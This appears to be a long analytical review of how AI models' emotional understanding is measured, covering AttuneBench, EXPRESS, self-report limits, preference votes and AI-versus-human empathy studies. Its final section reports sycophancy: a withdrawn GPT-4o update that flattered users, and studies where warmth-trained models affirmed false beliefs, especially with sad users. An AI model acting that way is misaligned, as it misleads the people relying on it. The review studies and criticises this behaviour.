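Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists, think even the term "functional emotions" overstates what Claude has. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes are part of the fear. They find no such reorganisation in Claude, where an emotion vector influences the output as any other feature of the context would. They also note that in brain studies, patterns of activity vary between instances of the same emotion, while Claude's vector for fear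 is consistent, which to them makes it look like a learned concept of fear.

The point about consistency is weaker than it seems. Averaging activations over 1,200 stories brings out whatever the stories have in common, however much they vary individually, so the method was bound to produce one vector per emotion. But the conclusion that Claude has emotion concepts is compatible with both papers. Having those concepts may also be enough for the inference claim, since someone can work out that Amy is disappointed without being disappointed themselves.

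### Concepts without a body

Some constructionists would question whether these are emotion concepts in the full sense. Frye and Lindquist argue that emotion words help people acquire concepts, which the brain then uses to regulate experience and behaviour in advance. On this account, a concept of fear helps the body get ready to run. Claude has no body to prepare, so a constructionist could say that it describes emotions without perceiving them.

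Barrett's public statements about AI are mostly about products that claim to read faces. Barrett (2017), in *Smile if you think robots can read our emotions*, argued that technology companies were spending billions on devices based on a scientific fallacy. In a later essay, which Bownds (2024) reproduces in *Think AI Can Perceive Emotion?*, Barrett writes that people perceive emotion in others by combining all their senses with signals from inside their own bodies, and interpreting the result in light of a lifetime of experience. Barrett thinks a voice and a heart rate are far too little information for an AI model to guess emotions well. This objection concerns how much information a system has, and leaves open whether a system with enough of it could perceive emotion.

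An unsigned Chinese summary of a talk by Barrett, *大脑如何创造情绪* ("How the brain creates emotions"), reports her view that a truly humanlike agent would need something like a body, meaning several systems that it has to keep in balance, though a functional equivalent might do instead of a physical one. This is second-hand, and it is about building a humanlike agent, which takes more than recognising that Amy is disappointed.

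Researchers have started to simulate such agents. In *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026), two agents regulate each other's simulated bodily states while exchanging symbols, and come to share emotion concepts and goals for their bodies. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), agents form emotion categories by combining bodily signals with what they sense around them, then adjust these categories by communicating. These simulations illustrate how emotion concepts could develop from regulating a body, but they don't rule out learning usable concepts in another way, such as from text.

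There are good reasons to think that understanding other people doesn't require a body. Someone reading a stranger's letter learns nothing from their own heartbeat about how the stranger felt. A doctor who has never had a panic attack can learn to recognise one from what patients say. Some writers even doubt that having an emotion requires a humanlike body. Goldenberg and Gross point to groups of people, which can show collective fear without having a single body. Vaidya (2025), in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, argues that a judgement is essential to anger and that no particular feeling or bodily state is. If that is right, a system that can represent the judgement has the most important part of the concept of anger.

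A constructionist can reply that the doctor still learned what fear is through a body and uses that knowledge to understand panic, while a language model has only other people's descriptions. The researcher Akila Kadambi, quoted by UCLA Health, makes the related point that a person's body registers uncertainty or exhaustion and that AI systems "have no equivalent".

How much this matters depends on what emotion concepts are based on. *Emotionless animals?*, a philosophical paper about whether Barrett's theory implies that other animals lack emotions, notes that the theory ties emotions to abstract concepts about social norms and expectations. Text contains plenty of information about these, so a language model should be able to learn such concepts well. But the paper also suggests changing the theory so that emotion concepts rest on sensory experience, as concepts of smells do. A model trained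 on text would then be like someone who has only read about the smell of petrol, and who could say where people notice it and what they compare it to but wouldn't recognise it.

Researchers could test part of this disagreement with questions whose answers depend on bodily experience that people seldom write about. For instance, they might ask how a small insult feels on the second night without sleep compared with the first, and check the answers against reports from people who had been through it. If models did worse than people on these questions but equally well on stories like Amy's, that would suggest that a body contributes something text doesn't. If models did as well as people on both, perceiving an emotion might still differ from describing it, but the difference wouldn't affect the models' answers, so no benchmark that scores answers could detect it.

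## Scoring models against what people say they felt

Amy is fictional, so nobody can ask her how she felt about her college letters. With real people, a benchmark can use their own accounts as the answer key, as CAREBench did with descriptions of recent events. In AttuneBench, people tag their own emotions during a conversation with a chatbot. EXPRESS hides the emotion words that people used about themselves on Reddit and has models fill them in. AttuneBench and EXPRESS test the inference claim more directly than an invented story can, and models score low on both. It is less clear whether the low scores mean that models read people badly.

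### Conversations tagged by the people who had them

For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 adults in the United States, all native English speakers. Five reported at least one mental health diagnosis and six reported none. For each conversation, the participant received a random topic from a list of 50, such as debt, siblings, breakups or gaming, and talked about it with one of eight chatbots without knowing which. The researchers told participants to draw on their real experiences and not to play a role. This produced 200 conversations, most five or six exchanges long.

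During each conversation, participants could tag any turn with one or more emotions and rate the intensity of each from 1 to 7. The tags came from the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a standard mood questionnaire with ten words for pleasant feelings, such as "inspired" and "proud", and ten for unpleasant ones, such as "ashamed" and "jittery". Participants also rated their mood on all 20 words before and after each conversation.

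Participants then went back through the conversation and corrected their tags. For each of the chatbot's replies, they answered at least ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had asked a follow-up question or tried to guide them. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they had wanted. The chatbot used these answers to write a second reply, and the participant wrote a third and compared all three in pairs. For example, if someone wanted to complain about their sister and got a list of tips, the data record that the reply gave advice, that the person didn't want any, and what they would have liked to hear.

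The models being tested read each conversation one turn at a time, without seeing what comes next. They predict the participant's tags, both sets of answers, and which replies the participant preferred.

Two companies, Pareto and Thoughtful, collaborated on the research, and one author also works at the University of Pennsylvania. Pareto has a team of paid annotators, and members of that team took part in the conversations, according to the paper. Pareto therefore gains if AI developers conclude that they need labels from people, but it has published the data and scoring code, so others can check the results.

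### Exact matches and near misses

*How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, an earlier version of the benchmark's website, quotes a participant who had read on TikTok that couples who start dating young are more likely to divorce. This frightened the participant, who was in such a relationship. The website describes the message as "two emotions at once". Suppose the participant tagged it "scared" and "upset", and a model predicted "afraid" and "upset". The main emotion score is:

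F1 = 2 × tags in common ÷ (tags predicted + tags reported)

Le Mau and colleagues used this same calculation to compare actors' faces with the predicted ones. Here it gives (2 × 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.5. The model would have received the same score for predicting "proud" and "upset", although "afraid" means almost the same as "scared".

AttuneBench therefore also has a score that gives partial credit. It places each word on a map of valence and arousal, using published ratings of English words, and calculates how similar two words are from the distance *d* between them:

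similarity = 1 − *d* ÷ (largest distance between any two of the 20 words)

If the similarity of "scared" and "afraid" is 0.95 (an invented figure), the overlap rises from 1 to 1.95 and the score from 0.5 to about 0.98. If "scared" and "proud" have a similarity of 0.1, predicting "proud" instead of "afraid" gives a score of only 0.55.

Partial credit works well for synonyms, but it can reward serious mistakes. "Scared" and "hostile" are both unpleasant and activated, so they are probably close on this map, although a frightened person and a hostile one need different replies. The matched photographs in the Hadza study avoided this problem.

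### Results for eleven models

Lubrano and colleagues tested 11 models from seven companies, which have since released stronger ones. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Emotions, exact F1 | Emotions, partial credit | What the person wanted | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.141 | 0.261 | 82% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.140 | 0.255 | 77% | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 0.137 | 0.227 | 83% | 52% |
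| Grok 4 | 0.135 | 0.269 | 78% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.133 | 0.278 | 82% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.106 | 0.257 | 82% | 45% |

Ten of the 11 models had an exact F1 between 0.133 and 0.141, and only Qwen's was clearly lower. Differences between models explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in this score and were not statistically significant overall. AttuneBench therefore can't rank these models by how well they name a person's emotions, though many readers would expect an emotional intelligence benchmark to do so.

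The scores are also low in absolute terms. If a participant chose two tags and a model picked two of the 20 words at random, its F1 would average 0.10. Even a fairly distant word earns some partial credit, so the partial-credit scores are lower than one would expect if the models mostly chose neighbouring words. Tagging was optional, so models may have lost marks by predicting an emotion where the participant had tagged none, or the reverse. If so, the scores partly measure how well a model predicts whether someone will tag an emotion at all.

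The models differed much more in predicting which of two replies the participant preferred. Their accuracy ranged from 45 to 65 per cent, where guessing gives 50. For five of the 11 models, the predicted ranking of the three replies tended to correlate negatively with the participant's. But the participant had written one of the three replies, so a model could do well partly by recognising or favouring human writing.

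Models' scores on one task were only weakly related to their scores on another. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 11 at predicting the preferred reply and the worst at predicting which features the person wanted in a reply. Across all models and conversations, the correlation between these two scores was −0.10, and the correlation between exact F1 and predicting the preferred reply was 0.03. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence consists of separate skills. This agrees with the uneven results on FACET, but noise also weakens correlations, and a score that hardly distinguishes the models is weak evidence about how their skills are related. AttuneBench's overall score hides the differences between tasks by combining them, and it ranges only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100.

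All 11 models were better at judging what a reply had done (83 to 86 per cent correct) than at judging what the person had wanted (77 to 83 per cent). This is unsurprising, since the reply is in the text but what the person wanted often has to be inferred. The gap suggests that a model can describe a conversation accurately and still misjudge whether the user wanted advice.

### Participants with diagnoses

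The average partial-credit score was 0.310 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. All 11 models scored lower for participants with a diagnosis. *Introducing AttuneBench* calls this worrying because people with mental health conditions may be most at risk when a model misreads them.

The warning is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison of six people without a diagnosis and five with one. Each participant contributed 2 to 50 conversations, so one person's way of tagging could have a large effect. The agreement between models adds little support, because they were all scored against the same people's tags. Other results were less discouraging. Models were slightly better at judging what replies had done in conversations with participants who reported anxiety or depression, and the overall score was slightly higher for participants with diagnoses than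 for those without.

Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the PANAS words may be less suited to how these participants express emotion, in which case the models' errors would be partly due to the answer key. They acknowledge that they didn't verify the diagnoses, that participants may have held back on sensitive topics, and that some people described past events as if they were happening at the time. They also caution that a good score doesn't show a model is safe to use with vulnerable people.

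### Filling in the word a writer used

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 271 emotion words to collect about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people had named their own emotions, so nobody had to tag the posts. A program searched for phrases such as "I feel", "I am" and "feeling" followed by an emotion word, allowing for a few words in between. It hid the emotion word in "I have felt extremely angry" but not in "I feel he was sad", because that sentence is about someone else. The resulting dataset, EXPRESS, contains 251 different emotion words. Its posts average 259 words, so a model usually has much more context than in a test item about Eve or Amy.

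GPT-4o supplied the writer's exact word 31 per cent of the time without examples, and 36 per cent with four similar posts as examples. RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model built to fill in missing words, scored 32 per cent without examples. That similar result suggests that much of this task is predicting how people phrase things, which doesn't necessarily require working out what they feel. The posts were public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

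Many of the wrong predictions were close in meaning to the writer's own word. Models often predicted "grateful" for "thankful", "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". They also used "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed" more often than people did, and "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired" less often. A model that calls every kind of irritation "frustrated" isn't far wrong on any one post, but it doesn't distinguish someone who is annoyed from someone who is demoralised.

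To allow for synonyms, Shu and colleagues also compared the words by their associations with eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment. "Angry" and "furious" have the same associations, so they count as a match. GPT-4o's best result rose only to 44 per cent, so synonyms explain some of its errors but not most. The score is strict, though, because it requires a match on all ten associations.

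Three experts on emotion then read 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different associations, and chose the better word without knowing whose it was. A majority preferred the model's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. A majority judged the two words equally good in 5 posts, and in the other 22 all three experts gave different answers. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.21). In one post, the writer says they feel "scared" to admit they like a certain video game, and GPT-4o had predicted "embarrassed". Most readers would accept either word, but the benchmark counts only "scared" as correct.

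The experts' preference shows that a plausible answer can differ from the person's own answer, and that even experts can't tell which is which. It doesn't show that the model knew the writers' feelings better than the writers did. A benchmark with an expert answer key would have marked many of these predictions as correct.

### The case for asking the person

People's own reports are the natural answer key for testing whether a model can infer what they feel, because observers can agree about someone's feelings and all be wrong. Observers' labels and self-reports can differ a great deal. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of emotion in podcasts, then tested them on recordings of people talking about themselves. One model's predictions of arousal, or how activated the speakers felt, agreed with observers'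 ratings of these recordings at 0.48, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect. Its agreement with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.03, a failure that testing against observers alone would have missed. The models predicted valence, or how pleasant the feeling was, more accurately, and the better ones reached about 0.3 against the speakers' reports.

The timing of a report also matters. The speakers in that dataset rated their feelings immediately after talking, and observers' ratings agreed with theirs at about 0.3 for valence and not at all for arousal. In another dataset, actors watched recordings of themselves before rating each segment, and agreement was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the delay. People who watch their own recordings see much of what an observer sees, and may report how they looked rather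 than how they felt. The actors were also performing, so the two datasets differ in more than timing, but the comparison is a reason to prefer reports made in the moment. AttuneBench's tags mix both kinds of report, since participants could add them during the conversation and revise them afterwards.

The theories of emotion differ on how much weight self-report deserves. On the basic emotion view, a man who insists he is only tired may be angry without recognising it, and his wife may be right to say so. On Barrett's theory, the person's own word has more authority, because the concept their brain uses is part of what makes the experience anger rather than fear. But the word someone picks for a researcher may not match the concept they were using a minute earlier, and the main difficulties with self-report come from this.

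### How finely people name their feelings

*Emotional Granularity Effects on Event-Related Brain Potentials during Affective Picture Processing* gives the example of two colleagues who are upset at a slight. One reports feeling angry, while the other reports feeling angry, anxious, sad and disgusted at once, which amounts to saying that he feels bad. The two differ in what psychologists call emotional granularity, which is how specific and differentiated a person's emotions are.

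To measure emotional granularity, researchers ask people to rate many emotions on many occasions. In *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity*, for example, participants rated 27 emotions from 0 to 100 in each survey. If someone's ratings of anger, fear and sadness always rise and fall together, that person has low granularity, as *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* explains. The extreme case is alexithymia, an inability to identify and describe one's emotions.

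Granularity affects a model's score even if the model understands two people equally well. Suppose both colleagues talk to a chatbot about the slight, and a model predicts "irritable" for each. The first has tagged only "irritable", so the F1 is 1. The second, who makes fewer distinctions between emotions, has tagged "irritable", "nervous", "upset" and "distressed", so the F1 is (2 × 1) ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.4.

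This could explain some of the gap between participants with and without diagnoses, since research links granularity to mental health. Nobody has tested this on AttuneBench. Researchers could roughly estimate participants' granularity from the mood ratings they gave before and after each conversation, at least for those who had dozens of conversations. They could then check whether models score lower for people who make fewer distinctions, whatever their diagnosis.

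PANAS also limits participants to a fixed list of words, which has none for anger, sadness, joy, relief or calm. A participant who missed their cat would have to choose a word like "distressed" or "upset", even if they felt quietly sad. This is the same forced-choice problem that arises with photographs, except that participants are labelling their own feelings. *Emergence of polarized opinions from free association networks* rejected PANAS for labelling people's associations because the list left out anger and included irrelevant words such as "active" and "strong". Psychologists designed PANAS to track general mood, and it does that well, but it is an odd choice for testing whether a model can tell one emotion from another.

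People can choose their own words instead. In *Using Freely Generated Labels Instead of Rating Scales to Assess Emotion*, participants described their current emotion in one or more words of their choice, and the positivity of these words closely matched their ratings of how pleasant they felt. EXPRESS shares this advantage because its Reddit writers also chose their own words. But it includes only people who named their feeling with one of the researchers' words. This excludes people who described a terrible week without naming an emotion, and they may be the ones a model most needs to understand.

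Naming a feeling may also change it. If emotions depend on concepts, a participant who picks "ashamed" from a list may turn a vague discomfort into shame. *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment* found that people made finer distinctions as they repeatedly reported their emotions in daily life. They may have come to feel more distinct emotions, or become better at describing them. One AttuneBench participant had 50 conversations, so the same tag may mean something slightly different in their later conversations than in their early ones.

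Self-reports can still reflect what people feel. In three studies published in 2004, Barrett tested whether people's reports reflect their feelings or just how they understand emotion words. There was some evidence that people's understanding of the words played a part, but the results were also consistent with reports that depend on the feelings themselves. Reports of how pleasant a feeling is are probably more trustworthy than a choice between "nervous" and "jittery", so a benchmark could give them more weight. Reports of intensity also need caution. *For better or for worse?* notes that people find it hard to rate the absolute strength of their inner experiences, and that showing them their previous rating improves the measurement.

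### Why the scores are low

A low score could mean that the model infers poorly, that the text contains too little information, or that the person's tags are too noisy for anyone to predict. Existing evidence suggests that all three contribute.

If poor inference were the main cause, people should do much better than models on the same material. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested this with 729 social media posts, many with images. The 123 writers labelled their own posts with the emotions they had expressed, using the 28 GoEmotions categories. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The average F1 across the categories was 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for those who differed on at least two of these. These figures aren't comparable with AttuneBench's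 F1, because the labels and the averaging differ.

The comparison somewhat favours the models. An emotion counted only if most annotators in a group chose it, so if one person chose "joy", another "excitement" and a third "love", none counted. The models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, so more of their labels counted. Their labels were no more precise than those of the annotators who resembled the writers, but they found more of the emotions that the writers had reported. Even allowing for the voting rule, the result makes it hard to attribute low scores to a weakness peculiar to language models.

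In AttuneBench's pilot study, by contrast, people may have done better than models. Three annotators predicted the tags in seven conversations and had F1 scores of 0.168 to 0.192, while the best model had 0.141. But the model's score comes from all 200 conversations, and the seven may have been easier. The comparison is fairer for predicting preferred replies, because the annotators and models were scored on the same seven conversations. One annotator scored 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, and the other two scored 63 and 72 per cent. The 11 models averaged 54 per cent.

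Some posts contain too little information for any reader to tell what the writer felt. One person in the study by Li and colleagues wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A stranger might guess the first two, but nothing in the text suggests optimism. El-Tawil and colleagues found that predictions of valence improved greatly when the speaker was talking about something personally important. One language model's agreement with the speakers rose from near zero on trivial material to 0.8 on the most significant. The same model had rated how significant each text was, so it may have given high ratings to texts that were easy for it to interpret. Still, people probably reveal more when they talk about something that matters to them.

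More text doesn't always help. When Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole posts instead of excerpts, which added about 1,000 words on average, its accuracy didn't change. Most models in AttuneBench also did no better overall when given the participant's initial mood ratings and psychological profile, though the researchers tried this on only 25 conversations. The models may be missing the kind of information a friend has, such as how the person usually talks when upset.

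There is also direct evidence of noise in participants' answers, though only from one conversation. By chance, one of the three annotators in the AttuneBench pilot had been the participant in one of its seven conversations. Weeks later, this person tried to predict their own earlier answers. They matched 81 per cent of their answers about what they had wanted from the chatbot and 60 per cent of their preferences between replies. They also gave a different rating of how well the chatbot's replies had fitted their needs. Across the seven conversations, the 11 models matched 80 per cent of participants' answers about what they had wanted, so on that task a typical model predicted other people's answers about as well as this person predicted their own.

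The most useful figure would be how well the participant reproduced their own emotion tags, but the pilot didn't report it. Suppose participants who tag a conversation again reach an F1 of 0.40 against their original tags, while strangers reach 0.18 and models 0.14. Then 0.40 would be a more sensible ceiling than 1, and models would be inferring most of what a stranger can infer from the text. If strangers reached 0.35 instead, the text would contain plenty of information that the models were missing. If close friends took the same test and did much better than strangers, the missing information would be knowledge about the person.

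Lubrano and colleagues plan a larger human comparison on all 200 conversations, with more annotators from a wider range of backgrounds. This would make the comparison between models and strangers fair. Finding the ceiling on scores would also require the original participants to tag their conversations again, ideally while they still remember how they felt but have forgotten which words they chose.

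## Human preference ratings

Asking people which of two replies they prefer is much simpler than having them tag their feelings turn by turn, and AI companies collect many such preferences. Some companies cite them as evidence that a model is emotionally intelligent.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it credited the model with greater "EQ" (emotional intelligence). *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports three comparisons in which human testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o for 57 to 63 per cent of queries. It illustrates EQ with the two models' replies to a user who is going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4o replied that it was sorry and listed six things to consider, such as drawing up a study plan. GPT-4.5 replied that one test doesn't define the person, and asked whether they wanted to talk about it or needed a distraction.

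Most people would probably find the second reply kinder, and it sensibly lets the user choose. But a student who has to resit the test on Monday might prefer the study plan, and an overall win rate can't show how often that happens.

At the launch of GPT-4.5, the OpenAI engineer Rapha Gontijo Lopes said that the team had measured EQ, which they also called "vibes", with prompts they had picked themselves. *OpenAI has launched GPT-4.5, but only for ChatGPT Pro users right now* (2025) quotes him as saying that they chose raters by "screening our trainers for the ones that most align with our vibes". Ratings from people who share the team's taste can only show how well the model matches that taste. Still, screening probably makes the ratings more consistent, and a company may reasonably want its model to have a particular manner.

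xAI asked ordinary users. During a two-week trial of Grok 4.1 in November 2025, they chose it over the previous version in 64.78 per cent of comparisons, according to The Decoder. On the ordinary Elo scale that is a lead of about 106 points, much smaller than the 380 points by which Grok 4.1 beat Grok 4 on EQ-Bench3's rescaled ratings from a judge model. The two results needn't conflict, because people use chatbots for all kinds of tasks, and emotional skill makes no difference to a spreadsheet formula. For the same reason, the users' votes are better evidence of Grok 4.1's general appeal than of its emotional intelligence.

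Companies still compete on these qualities. In June 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to make it more conversational and better at giving advice (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*).

### What an arena vote records

The best-known public vote takes place on LMArena. Visitors to the site choose the better of two replies without knowing which models wrote them, according to a Botcrawl article about Grok 4.1. The site converts the votes into Elo-style ratings. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 ranked first with a rating of 1483, 31 points ahead of its closest competitor. With that lead, voters would prefer it to the competitor about 54 times in 100.

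A vote records that one person preferred one reply to another when they read them. It doesn't record why, or whether the voter had the problem they described or made it up to test the models. It also can't record what the person did next.

Individual votes are noisy too. AttuneBench's pilot study showed that people don't always make the same choice twice. Large numbers of votes reduce this noise, and comparing two replies has an advantage over rating each one separately. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that people apply very different standards when they rate empathy on a scale, but tend to agree on which of two replies is more empathetic.

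Voters may also favour a reply because it is long or neatly formatted. Since 2024, LMArena's operators have published rankings that correct for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. They do this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, a simplified version is:

log-odds that voters prefer A = *b*_A − *b*_B + *c* × (*l*_A − *l*_B) ÷ (*l*_A + *l*_B)

Here *b* is a model's strength apart from length, *l* is the length of its reply, and *c* is how much voters favour length. Suppose two models are equally strong, one writes 400 words and the other 200, and *c* is 0.6 (an invented figure). The last term is then 0.2, and the longer reply wins about 55 per cent of the votes. Because the last term accounts for this advantage, the corrected ratings of the two models are the same.

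The operators could add a similar term for warmth, but it is less clear whether they should. Warmth is a distraction when someone wants a bug fixed, but it is part of a good reply to someone who has just lost a parent. Correcting for it in that case would remove some of the skill that the vote is supposed to measure. Without the correction, though, a model can gain votes by being warm even when its answer is wrong.

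### AI replies and crisis-line volunteers

Psychologists have compared replies from models and people under more controlled conditions. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale and chose the one that addressed the experience better.

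In the first two experiments, the human writers were five members of the public whom the researchers picked from a group of ten for their compassionate replies. In the other two, they were five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The table shows how much higher participants rated GPT-4's replies for compassion than the human writers' replies, and how often they preferred GPT-4's.

| Human writers | Participants | Lead, source hidden | Lead, source shown | Preferred GPT-4, hidden | Preferred GPT-4, shown |
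|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected public | 54 | 0.58 | – | – | – |
| Selected public | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |
| Crisis volunteers | 58 | – | 0.50 | – | – |

GPT-4 led in every experiment, and its lead was larger when the experience was bad. Studies in healthcare have found similar results. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* cites 15 comparisons in which raters didn't know the source of the replies. In 13 of them, raters found the AI replies more empathic than those of practitioners.

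When Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared the trained volunteers with the selected members of the public, raters found the volunteers no more compassionate and preferred neither group's replies. Perhaps the training doesn't improve short written messages, since these volunteers normally talk to people by phone and can ask them questions. Or the ratings may not reflect what the training teaches, which presumably includes finding out whether a caller is in danger. The experiments show that people preferred GPT-4's paragraphs to those of ten human writers, but not that GPT-4 gives better support than a crisis line.

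In the last experiment, participants also rated how well each reply expressed understanding, validation and care, and GPT-4 led on all three. The questions about understanding included whether the reply paraphrased the experience, which a model can do without inferring anything the person left unsaid. Those about validation included whether the reply agreed with the person, so the scale can't distinguish support from flattery.

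### The same words from a person

Telling participants who wrote each reply cut GPT-4's lead by more than half. They may have marked GPT-4 down, given the human writers extra credit, or both. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the label by using only AI-written replies in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one study, which Nautilus describes, about 1,000 people shared a recent emotional experience. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT would reply and half that a person would. People who believed that a person had replied reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

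Participants also found replies labelled as human less empathic and less supportive when they thought the writer had used AI. The label effect appeared with short and long replies, different delays and different language models. Rubin and colleagues found that it came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the recipient's feelings and caring about them.

If people rate identical words differently because of a label saying who wrote them, their ratings reflect their beliefs about the writer as well as the text. They may have good reasons to take the writer into account. A friend who writes "I'm here for you" is making a kind of promise and may later help in person, while a chatbot that writes the same sentence is promising less.

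The label effect matters most when researchers compare models with people. Hiding the source keeps the label from directly influencing ratings, but chatbot users normally know they are talking to a model, so blind ratings may overstate how supported they would feel. In an arena, voters know that both replies come from models, so the effect should largely cancel out. An arena ranking can therefore be a fair guide to which model's replies people prefer, even if the same voters would feel more supported by a person.

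### Choosing a person and preferring the chatbot's reply

In the first of four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 152 people imagined 20 distressing situations, such as going to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose either a person or ChatGPT-4o and received a reply from that source. They chose the person 57 per cent of the time, but rated ChatGPT's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale that covered how empathetic a reply was and how comforted and validated it made them feel. A second study, with 196 students, produced similar results.

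Participants also thought that ChatGPT had put more effort into its replies. Five research assistants had each written 40 of the human replies, while ChatGPT probably took a few seconds per reply. People apparently judged effort from the text, and in the second study, replies that seemed more effortful made them feel more heard. That feeling can be real even though they were probably wrong about the effort. A high rating for "understanding" should be read with the same caution, since people judge that from the text too.

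Research assistants who have to write 40 sympathetic messages may not write their best, so these comparisons may favour ChatGPT. In their third study, Wenger and colleagues used higher-quality human replies, including some from the crisis-line volunteers. In the fourth, 148 people described situations from their own lives, and the researchers obtained replies to some of them from the sources the participants had chosen. Wenger and colleagues report the same overall pattern across the four studies. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also finds that people rate AI-written language as more empathic, rate it lower when they think it comes from AI, and still prefer empathy from a person.

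SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site, reports on five newer experiments in which 1,233 people imagined everyday troubles, such as missing a promotion, and read replies from three older language models or from ordinary people, without knowing which. The models' replies left people calmer when the emotion was anger or fear, but there was no clear difference for sadness. Adding or removing statements that the person's feelings made sense hardly changed how useful people found a reply. Concrete steps, such as a breathing exercise or a plan for what to do next, seemed to help more, whether a model or a person wrote them.

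This fits the finding that labeling a reply as human-written matters most for replies about shared feelings, since a breathing exercise works equally well whoever suggests it. It also suggests that in OpenAI's example, GPT-4o's six suggestions, although rather general, might have helped the student more than GPT-4.5's sympathy.

Longer contact with a chatbot can also make it seem more empathic without making people trust it more. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 people rated chatbots' empathy at 68 on average after five days of friendly conversation and at 52 after keeping a journal instead. Their trust in chatbots was almost the same in both cases. Users also disagree in ways that an average doesn't show. One participant in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*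 called the chatbot's "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another thought its message was kind despite knowing it was automated.

### When people prefer agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model flattering and too quick to agree. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. A preference test had therefore missed a serious fault in how the model treated people.

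*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) cites earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and also attributed it to human judgements that favour agreeable replies.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warmth itself makes models less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions with definite answers, including questions about general knowledge and medicine.

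In the main analysis, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. In an example from a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models will reject the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm model may call coughing "an interesting response" to one.

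Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors. The study shows that a company that makes its model warmer to please users may also make it less accurate, particularly for users who are sad. It doesn't show that people prefer the wrong answers, because nobody voted on them.

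Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is the main cause. They trained three smaller models on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same collection, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The original replies did about as much damage overall as the warm ones. On a test of truthfulness, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either version. They attribute the damage mostly to the mismatch between the casual, multi-turn conversations used in training and tests that ask a single question.

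Both studies' findings could be correct for the models they tested. The three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained in a cold style were much larger, and larger models may tolerate extra training better. In the Oxford study, the smallest model was the only one whose score on a general knowledge test fell noticeably after warmth training.

Warmth also had a drawback in Shi and colleagues' own data. When the training questions resembled the tests, replies that were always warm lowered an honesty score by 9 to 23 points, depending on the model. Replies whose tone suited the task, such as firm for false claims and warm for emotional support, gave better honesty scores on all three models. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training made models warmer and safer but modestly less accurate. Warmth therefore doesn't have to make a model unsafe, but developers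 need to check for side effects.

If a model is warmer and less accurate, people in a preference vote who don't know the right answer will notice only the warmth, whether or not it causes the errors.

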